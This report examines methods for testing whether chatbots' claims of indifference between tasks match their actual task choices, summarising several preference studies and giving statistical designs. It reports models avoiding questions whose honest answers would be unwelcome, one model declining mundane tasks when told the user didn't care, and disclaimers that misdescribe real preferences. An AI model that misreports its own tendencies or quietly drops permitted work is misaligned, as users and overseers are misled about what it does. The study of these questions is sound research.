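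The two tasks in a pair should take about the same amount of work. If the poem needs 150 tokens and the list needs 600, a chatbot that picks the poem may be picking it because it is shorter. The researcher can assign each task separately a few times, measure the average output (including any reasoning), and ask for more lines or words in the shorter task until the lengths match. These trial runs also show how difficult the tasks are. If the chatbot makes mistakes in a third of its lists, it may avoid lists because it is bad at them.

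Each task should come first in exactly half of the trials. Choosing the order at random each time is less reliable when there are few trials. With ten trials per pair, random ordering will put one task first at least seven times in about a third of pairs.

The researcher should also run a version with two more options, "do neither" and "let the user decide". A chatbot that values the tasks equally might let the user decide, but it has no reason to choose "do neither". If it always lets the user decide, it may be indifferent or it may have learned to defer, so the researcher still needs the version without these options.

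Another design comes closer to the original question, though none of the studies below used it. The researcher assigns the chatbot one of the tasks at random and offers to swap it for the other. A chatbot that doesn't mind which task it does should swap about as often whether it was assigned the poem or the list, while one that prefers the poem should swap more often when assigned the list. A chatbot trained to be accommodating may rarely swap, so this design could miss weak preferences.

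### What 20 models chose

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on 20 models from ten providers. In the first, each trial offered two batches of the same kind of task, one twice as large as the other. Three kinds were tedious and three were creative. For each model and kind of task, the researchers fitted a curve:

P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the smaller batch, a and b are fitted constants, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers averaged each curve over the same range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative work from the average for tedious work. If a model chose the smaller batch 80% of the time for tedious work and 45% for creative work of the same length, the gap would be 35 percentage points. A general dislike of long answers would raise both figures, so it can't easily explain the gap.

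More capable models tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between gap size and a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models chose the smaller tedious batch more often, but they also chose the larger creative batch more often, so they were not simply saving effort.

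In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They created a tenth category, called leisure, by letting models write freely and having a language model invent questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model rated the leisure questions highest, and all 20 gave low ratings to requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations.

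The highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart. A gap of d points corresponds to this probability that the higher-rated option wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For 600 points, the result is 97%. A model with a gap that large is not indifferent between those two categories. If it said it didn't mind which kind of question it got, that would be a false description of its choices.

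The leisure result is harder to interpret than the size of the gap suggests. A language model wrote all 20 leisure questions, while people wrote the other 180, so the models may have responded partly to the style. Having a language model write the questions in every category would remove that doubt. The leisure questions also lead to text that models readily produce, so the models may have picked them because the answers were easiest to write. That would still be a preference, but not necessarily one for reflective topics themselves.

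A further analysis found that models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions were rated about 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, enough to lose to them roughly 86% of the time. A disclaimer that hid this tendency could mislead a user. For example, if a chatbot says it doesn't mind whether it comments on the plot or the prose of a user's novel, the user wouldn't expect it to choose whichever is less embarrassing.

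The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. Models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work over real estate, but they agreed with each other less than they had about questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for the nine economic sectors and 0.79 for the ten question categories. A researcher therefore can't assume that one model's ranking of work applies to another.

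Across all 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles among the questions (a correlation of −0.67). Without the six models that had a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion, and could easily be due to chance.

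Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent a model's behaviour is. The filtered results matter more for a study of disclaimers, because a cycle caused by position bias doesn't show that the model lacks a ranking of the tasks themselves.

These experiments provide strong evidence that many models have preferences between kinds of task. They don't test disclaimers, because the models had to choose and the researchers didn't record whether the models would have claimed to have no preference. The researchers compared each question with only nine others, and apparently made each comparison once per model. That is enough to rank categories, but not to show that a model would consistently choose one particular question over another.

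The experiments also don't include base models. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences emerged without anyone intending them, because developers have no reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. But only a comparison with the base model could show whether the aversion came from pretraining text.

### Task choices in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has reported similar experiments in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. It gave Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, pairs of tasks and told the model to complete whichever task it preferred in each pair. The tasks included opt-outs such as "Do nothing", and Anthropic used the average rating of these opt-outs as a neutral baseline.

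The baseline separates tasks that Opus 4 merely liked less from tasks it would rather not do. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. But an opt-out task only measures whether the model would rather do something than nothing. Opus 4 could rate both the poem and the list well above the baseline and still be indifferent between them.

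One of the highest-rated tasks was writing a short poem about a philosophical concept. But Anthropic found no consistent preference between types of task, such as creative writing and recalling facts, so the poem's high rating may have been due to something specific to that request.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger experiment with 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real usage. Anthropic again had the model complete the task it chose. The model tended to choose helpful, harmless and difficult tasks. Its ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4 had leaned slightly towards easier tasks, but it chose from a different pool, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

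Anthropic also checked whether the ranking depended on the wording. It asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging, and in another version told the model that other agents would complete the tasks it didn't choose. The rankings from these versions correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.89. When Anthropic asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences was only 0.48. The lower correlation is good evidence that the model wasn't just choosing the task it thought most helpful, an obvious alternative explanation for any assistant's choices.

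In one example, Mythos Preview chose to develop an art experience about the senses of a non-human animal rather than design a cheap water filter. It explained that the filter was more useful but the art project was captivating. In general, it described itself as drawn to philosophical tasks that combine several disciplines.

Anthropic tested part of this account by changing the tasks. Mythos Preview liked inventing a language, but it liked the task much less when it was reduced to making a simple vocabulary list. It liked inventing new kinds of music or mathematics as much as inventing languages. These results fit the model's explanation that it likes complexity and novelty.

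An outside assessment in the same system card gave weaker evidence that the model knows its own preferences. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, found that Mythos Preview was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred. Among harmless tasks, though, these reports only weakly predicted what it chose to do. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

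This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the model favoured difficult tasks. Eleos tested two earlier versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic also included harmful tasks in its pool and told the model in its standard prompt that the choice was "entirely up to you", which may have encouraged it to answer as it would when describing its tastes. Whatever the explanation, if a model's claims to prefer a harmless task are unreliable, its claims to have no preference may be just as unreliable.

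Mythos Preview had said it was reluctant to write in an upbeat corporate style. Eleos also found that it did such tasks without protest when instructed to, but declined many of them when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It didn't do this with other mundane tasks. Researchers who give a model the option to decline may therefore need to make clear that the user won't mind, because otherwise the model's training to be helpful can outweigh a real reluctance.

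Anthropic has since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card published that November, found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

### Choosing between rooms of letters

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* gave three Claude models more freedom than a choice between two tasks. The researchers first asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each, and identified its favourite topics from the most common keywords. They then placed the model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from a user. The letters in one room were about its favourite topics, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

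Each session began with a tour that previewed every letter. The model could then move between rooms and open letters, and it had to reply to each one it opened. The researchers assigned the letters to different rooms in each session so that a preference for Room 1 wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for the letters in it.

The researchers also varied how many coins the model paid or earned for each choice. In one version, the model had 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the room with its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In another, it earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Visits to the favourite room are stronger evidence of a preference when the model gives up coins to make them, although the coins may not have mattered much to it.

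The study found reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, but they were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. Where they held, they are evidence against instability, since a model that moved around at random wouldn't keep returning to the topics it had named. The correlations could also reflect the general appeal of those letters compared with drudgery and criticism. Filling the favourite room with topics that a different model had named would be one control for this.

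Even on the initial questions, what Opus 4 said it preferred differed from what it did. When the researchers let it start on any topic it wanted, the most common keywords were "liminal" and "spaces", and "consciousness" was not among the top ten. When they asked it to describe its tastes by saying what it would most like to talk about if it could choose anything, "consciousness" came first, with 74 mentions.

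The experiment tested whether models' claims to have preferences were accurate, not whether their disclaimers were. If a model had claimed to have no interests, the researchers would have had nothing to put in the favourite room. They met this problem in a separate experiment with a wellbeing questionnaire, which most of the commercial models they tried declined to answer up to 80–100% of the time. They therefore chose models whose developers had not trained them to avoid such answers.

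The room design could still work for a chatbot that disclaims preferences. The researcher would put a different kind of work in each room, such as requests for poems in one and lists to sort in another, without first asking what the chatbot likes. If the chatbot said it didn't mind what it worked on but spent most sessions answering requests for poems, whichever room they were in, its behaviour would contradict its statement.

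### Whether doing the task gives the model a stake

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices with real consequences. Someone who says they would order the salad may order the chips when they have to eat the meal. Researchers have applied the term "revealed preferences" to language models in different ways.

Gu and colleagues use "stated preference" for a model's answer to a general question and "revealed preference" for its answer in a concrete scenario. In one scenario, the model plays Peter, a man who earns $80,000, and has to say which of two women he likes. Wang and colleagues object that this is still hypothetical, because the model had no reason to think it was making an actual choice. The objection is convincing because both answers are statements that differ only in how specific the question is.

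The general questions and the scenarios also aren't always about the same thing. In the dating example, the general question was whether people put looks before money, so a model could answer yes and still choose the richer partner in a scenario without contradicting itself. In another example, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but it would not swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second.

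They also excluded Claude from the comparison because it had answered so many general questions neutrally that there was no stated principle to compare with its choices. That made sense for their purposes, but it left out the model whose behaviour was most relevant to disclaimers.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried to give models a stake by describing consequences for the models themselves. Eight models played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five of the game's six versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight, or deletion, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at each level.

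If a model weighs the points against the penalty, it should choose 3 when the penalty is mild and stop doing so when the penalty becomes severe enough. To find that point, the researchers fitted this equation:

logit P(chooses 3) = β₀ + β₁ × severity

The probability crosses 50% at a severity of −β₀/β₁. For example, if β₀ is 4 and β₁ is −0.8, the model chooses 3 about 98% of the time at severity 0, half the time at severity 5, and 2% of the time at severity 10.

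Testing the eight models with six consequences gave 48 combinations. Severity had a statistically significant relationship with the choices in 23 of them. But when Mikaelson and colleagues also considered the size and pattern of the changes, they found meaningful coherence in only five combinations and no detectable trade-off in 26.

These results suggest that most of the models had no stable way of trading points against consequences for themselves. They are much weaker evidence that the models lack preferences in general. The prompt told the models to maximize their points, so one that always chose 3 may have been following the instruction. Nobody carried out the penalties, and the game gave the models no reason to believe that anyone would. The choices also didn't involve tasks, so a model could be incoherent about deletion and still firmly prefer tasks involving poems.

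Other choices without real consequences can also change considerably with the prompt. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a measure it had suggested for its own welfare and being slightly helpful to a user. It chose the welfare measure 59% of the time when the prompt didn't say who was asking, and 83% when the question came from Anthropic's welfare team.

Making the model do the task means its choice is no longer hypothetical, but the model may still have nothing to gain or lose by choosing. A person who chooses to alphabetize a list loses time they could have spent on something else, while a chatbot just writes a few hundred tokens before the conversation ends. Wang and colleagues compare their design to what economists call an incentive-compatible procedure, where people do best by choosing what they really prefer. That comparison assumes that it matters to the model which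 task it does, which nobody has established.

Requiring the model to do the work may not change its choice much. One of Anthropic's alternative prompts for Mythos Preview didn't require the model to complete the task it picked, and the resulting ranking was among those that correlated at 0.73 or more. That prompt was also more casual, so the effect of the requirement isn't clear. A cleaner test would use two prompts that differ only in whether they end with an instruction to do the chosen task.

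Even when a model has no stake in which task it does, its task choices are better evidence about a disclaimer than its hypothetical choices, because users would encounter them. Suppose an agent doesn't have time for every job on its list. If it says it doesn't mind which jobs it does but always leaves the sorting until last, its statement has misled the user, whether or not sorting is any burden to the agent.

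### Forty pairs with a claim of indifference

To compare a chatbot's statements with its choices, suppose a researcher asks which task it prefers in each of 60 pairs of harmless tasks, matched for length and difficulty. The chatbot says it doesn't mind which task it gets in 40 of the pairs and names a preference in the other 20. The researcher then offers each pair 20 times in new conversations, ten times in each order, and has the chatbot do the task it picks. The researcher also puts 40 separate placebo pairs through the same procedure.

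If the chatbot picks at random, each pair is like 20 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, is:

2 × 21,700 / 2²⁰ ≈ 4.1%

Here 21,700 is the number of sequences of 20 choices in which a particular task wins at least 15 times, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible sequences. Since either task could be the winner, chance alone should produce such a split in about 1.7 of every 40 pairs. Position bias can't raise that number for an indifferent chatbot, because it helps both tasks equally across the two orders.

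| Pairs | Number | Split of 15 to 5 or wider | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says it doesn't mind | 40 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot names a preference | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Placebo pairs | 40 | 3 | 1.7 |

Twelve lopsided pairs are far too many to be luck, since a chatbot that picked at random would produce five or more only about 2% of the time. The placebo pairs are close to chance, so the method isn't creating much of the apparent preference. The claim of indifference is therefore probably false for most of the 12 lopsided pairs.

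But the chatbot's statements are still informative. Only 30% of the pairs were lopsided when it said it didn't mind, compared with 80% when it named a preference. If it disclaimed preferences out of a habit unrelated to its choices, the two percentages should be similar. This chatbot seems to disclaim preferences too often, but it does so more when it has no strong preference. The researcher should also check that in the 16 lopsided pairs where the chatbot named a preference, it mostly picked the task it had named.

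One or two of the 12 lopsided pairs may still be due to chance. The researcher can offer each of the 12 pairs another 20 times and check whether the model again chooses the same task at least 15 times. If the model has no real preference between the two tasks, the probability of that is about 2%.

The results for the other 28 pairs don't prove that the chatbot was right about them. If it picks one task 70% of the time, 20 trials will produce a split of 15 to 5 or wider only about 42% of the time, so the test would miss more than half of such preferences.

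Combining pairs can reveal a lean that is too weak to detect in any one of them. Suppose each of the 28 pairs has a creative task and a clerical one, and the chatbot picks the creative task in 325 of the 560 trials, or 58%. Random choices would average 280, with a standard deviation of about 12, so 325 is nearly four standard deviations too high. The chatbot leans towards creative work, even though no single pair shows a clear preference. "I don't mind" would be close enough to the truth for a user with one poem and one list, but a 58% lean could noticeably change which work gets done at a company that lets the chatbot choose among thousands of jobs.

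## When no ranking appears: indifference, incomparability or instability

Some pairs of tasks stay close to an even split however the researcher tests them. Suppose the chatbot picks the poem about half the time whether it comes first or second, so position bias isn't producing the result. The chatbot doesn't seem to have a strong hidden preference, but it might be indifferent between the tasks, have no way of ranking them, or choose erratically.

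### How much an even split rules out

If the chatbot picks each task ten times in 20 trials, its true rate of picking the poem could be from 27% to 73%. If the split stays even, the range narrows to 40–60% after 100 trials and 45–55% after 400. No number of trials can show that the rate is exactly 50%, so the researcher should decide in advance how small a lean must be to ignore.

A confusing question can produce an even split for any pair, so, as in the earlier tests, the researcher should check that pairs with an obvious winner don't also split evenly.

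The two tasks might also be close together in an otherwise clear ranking. Comparing each with a third task gives a first hint. If the poem and the list both beat a crossword about 85% of the time, they are probably close. If the poem beats it 85% of the time and the list only 55%, a Bradley–Terry ranking predicts that the poem will beat the list about 82% of the time, so an even split between them would be hard to reconcile with a single ranking.

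Token probabilities don't show why a model gives no ranking. Kangyu Wang points out that equality, uncertainty and incommensurability (a common philosophical term for what this report calls incomparability) can all spread a model's probabilities evenly.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by making one option slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two careers were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It still doesn't seem better, so the original careers were not equal.

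Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument in 2002. R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Leonard Savage had hinted at the idea in 1954.

To apply it to the chatbot, call the poem X, the list Y and an improved poem X+. The researcher can't assume that the chatbot will see a change as an improvement, so the first step is to compare the two poems. Suppose X is a poem about a stapler and X+ is a poem about a lighthouse, and the chatbot picks the lighthouse 95% of the time, averaged over both orders. A share of 95% corresponds to a utility gap of 2.94. If X and Y have equal utilities, the Bradley–Terry model gives:

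logit P(X+ over Y) = (u_X+ − u_X) + (u_X − u_Y) = 2.94 + 0

The lighthouse poem should therefore beat the list about 95% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, the change of subject nearly always decides the choice between two poems but hardly affects the choice between a poem and the list, which suggests incomparability. With 100 trials, the margin of error around 55% is about ten percentage points, so the researcher could easily distinguish 55% from 95%.

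The researcher should improve the list too. If the tasks are incomparable, neither improvement should decide the choice. If a better list beats the original poem 95% of the time but the lighthouse poem beats the original list only 55% of the time, the chatbot may be ignoring the poem's subject when the alternative is a different kind of task.

No published study seems to have run this test on a language model, starting with two options that the model chooses equally often. The closest case is GPT-4o's choice between money and a car, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as indifference. Changing the sum decided the choice, as indifference predicts. But the changes were large, and a large improvement to one of two incomparable options can also make it the preferred one.

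Philosophers disagree about what the test establishes. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't separate incomparability from vagueness in "better than". Chang thinks some pairs are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think one option may be better, or the two equal, even if the chooser can't tell. For a study of disclaimers, vagueness and parity lead to much the same conclusion, that the chatbot has no settled choice to report. Ignorance is different because more time to reason might produce one.

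Kangyu Wang's more basic objection is that choices alone can never clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. On this view, a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of somebody who has to decide, and isn't weighing aims of its own. The objection is a good reason to treat a 55% result as evidence against simple indifference but not as proof of incomparability, especially since the same number can arise in other ways.

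### Options that are hard to compare

A chatbot that values the poem and the list equally could still produce the 55% result if it is bad at comparing unlike things. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that two options are easier to compare when their difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar they are. In one of their examples, a phone plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A plan at $11 and $3.45 is clearly better, because the monthly fees are almost identical. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is harder to judge, because the lower data price has to make up for a much higher fee.

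In their experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when they repeated the problems with the hardest tradeoffs than when they repeated the easiest ones. These results don't establish whether dissimilarity affects language models in the same way.

A simplified version of this idea divides the utility gap by a dissimilarity, d:

logit P(X+ over Y) = (u_X+ − u_Y) / d

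Let d be 1 when comparing two poems and 15 when comparing a poem with a list. The lighthouse poem still beats the stapler poem 95% of the time, but against the list its logit is 2.94 / 15, or about 0.20, so it wins only 55% of the time. This chatbot has a complete ranking, in which the original poem and the list are exactly equal.

Several improvements are more informative than one. The researcher can write a series of poem tasks, where the chatbot picks each one over the previous one 95% of the time, and compare them all with the same list. The table shows what to expect if each step adds 2.94 to the poem's utility. The last column assumes the chatbot picks at random until the poem is about eight steps better, then nearly always picks the poem.

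| Steps of improvement | Equal and easy to compare | Equal but hard to compare | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | over 99% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99% | 88% | over 95% |
| 15 | over 99% | 95% | over 95% |

The poem's share rises steadily from the first step if the comparison is merely hard, but stays flat and then rises quickly if the tasks are incomparable. This difference is hard to detect at the first step, where it takes nearly 800 trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 50%. At the fifth step, about 35 trials are enough to distinguish 73% from 50%.

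Real curves will be less tidy. An arbitrary pick can still favor one option, so the flat part might be at 70% or 20% instead of 50%. The curve could also climb gradually if the chatbot has several ways of weighing the tasks and they switch from favoring one task to the other at different points.

Some evidence of gradual change comes from choices about money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* moved step by step from one investment portfolio to another and found that the models' log-odds changed smoothly and in a consistent direction. But portfolios that differ in a few numbers are probably easier to compare on a single scale than a poem and a list are.

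### Better and worse versions against a fixed alternative

For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each event description they took from Mazeika and colleagues' study, which made a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reliably recover. They then had 16 model configurations compare every step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order of presentation. The configurations included GPT-5.4 in three sizes, Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, and some models were tested both with and without reasoning.

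For each ladder and fixed statement, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. Models passed 59.5% of the time on average, ranging from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Under a more forgiving test, 77.2% of cases showed a statistically significant trend across the steps.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But this preference often didn't carry over when they compared each step with something else.

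A model fails this test only if it chooses a statement less often after the statement has improved, which is better evidence of instability than of incomparability. Incomparability predicts a flat curve, which passes. Passing doesn't establish a coherent ranking either. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat, and a model that always picks the statement being improved passes automatically.

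The test is also very strict, because one close call that goes the wrong way can make a whole seven-step curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues set the software to pick the most probable token, so the ten repetitions in each order probably added little information. Reasoning helped considerably in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest one's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%. Some of the instability may therefore come from making the models answer without reasoning first.

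The middle-sized GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, with and without reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues found more coherent choices in more capable models. The two studies measured coherence differently and used different options. Ajayi and colleagues left out jobs and work activities because they couldn't clearly rank better and worse versions of them, so we can learn little about poems and lists from their results.

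Their experiment also doesn't replace a small-improvement test, because they didn't select pairs that started from an even split. Reanalysing their data wouldn't fully solve this, since the answers had so little randomness that an even split would often mean the model chose the same letter in both orders.

### Several rankings in one model

A mixture of firm preferences can also look like indecision. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Although KitKats usually beat M&M's, they did only slightly better than M&M's against fruit snacks. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, but the same results could come from a group in which everyone has a firm ranking. In Si's example, 58% of people rank both chocolates above fruit,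 39% rank fruit first, and 3% rank it between the two.

The chatbot could produce its 55% in the same way if different runs followed different rankings.

| Share of runs | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Improved poem | Poem | List |
| 40% | List | Improved poem | Poem |
| 5% | Improved poem | List | Poem |
| 5% | List | Poem | Improved poem |

Although no single run involves any indecision, the rows add up to the original poem beating the list 50% of the time, the improved poem beating the original 95%, and the improved poem beating the list 55%.

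Some results can rule out such a mixture. In a mixture, if A beats B in 90% of runs and B beats C in 90%, both must happen in at least 80% of runs, so A must beat C in at least 80%. Si shows that if A beats C in only 60%, the results could come from one person who finds A and C hard to compare, but not from any mixture of people whose choices depend only on how much they value each option. A researcher could look for triples like this among the chatbot's tasks.

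*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* looks for mixtures of orderings in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

The paper first tests whether a single ranking with ordinary random noise could explain the answers. In that case, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. In nearly all cases, the models' answers broke this rule more often than chance would explain, and they still did so when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

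The paper then fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings:

P(X over Y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(uₖX − uₖY)]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking k, and uₖX and uₖY are the utilities of X and Y in that ranking. αₖ is the chance of a purely random pick (not the position bias from the earlier equation), and σ converts a utility gap into a probability. In the sacrifice dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

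This is good evidence against a single ranking with the same kind of noise in every comparison, but weaker evidence that the models contain several rankings, because hard comparisons can break the same rule. The paper acknowledges that no independent evidence confirms the rankings it infers.

Even where the mixture fits well, the rankings may not represent competing values. The paper also found several rankings for city populations, which have a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The paper attributes such results to persistent confusion about particular items.

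### Rankings held together or one at a time

Several rankings can produce incomparability if they all apply at once. Kangyu Wang borrows an analogy from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang imagines an AI agent that prefers an option only if all its internal rankings favour it. One ranking might give more weight to originality and favour the poem, while another gives more weight to usefulness and favours the list. Changing the poem's subject wouldn't reverse the second ranking, so the agent would remain undecided, but a large enough improvement to the poem might reverse it.

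Indifference has a different cause in this kind of model. It arises when none of a person's priorities gives them a reason to care which option is chosen. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of deciding whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

A mixture of rankings can fit the chatbot's choices even if the rankings don't apply together. One wording might bring out a ranking that favours the poem, and another might bring out one that favours the list. This would be instability, because the chatbot would choose firmly every time but its choice would depend on the wording.

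The researcher can check this by calculating the poem's share separately for each wording. If the share is 95% in half of the wordings and 5% in the other half, the even split comes from instability. If it is near 50% in every wording, differences between wordings aren't the cause, but the chatbot might still follow a different ranking from one run to the next. In a reasoning model, for example, an early sentence about usefulness could settle the choice in favour of the list. Reading the reasoning may show whether the model weighed both considerations or mentioned only one, although the reasoning may not reflect what determined the pick.

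### Asking the chatbot which kind of indecision it has

Asking the chatbot whether the two tasks are equal or impossible to rank would be simpler, but models may not recognise incomparability even in a description of someone else's preferences. Neutral answers such as those that Mahajan and colleagues collected may therefore not distinguish the two cases. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles that the ranking left incomparable. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

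If models treat their own choices the same way, a simple rule could produce lopsided choices between incomparable tasks. The chatbot might always choose the task with the single most appealing feature, and so seem to have a preference even though it had no overall ranking of the two.

A better question lets the chatbot accept both tasks. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that let people choose one or more items from a menu. People who were indifferent lost nothing by choosing every item, because they didn't mind which one they got.

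The researcher could similarly offer the chatbot the poem, the list, or "either one, chosen at random", and then repeat the offer with the improved poem. An indifferent chatbot that first answered "either one" should now choose the poem. If it still answers "either one", the tasks may be incomparable, or the answer may be a polite habit. Offering a choice between the two poems helps to separate these explanations. A chatbot that answers "either one" to that offer, but picks the lighthouse poem 95% of the time when it has to choose, is probably answering out of habit.
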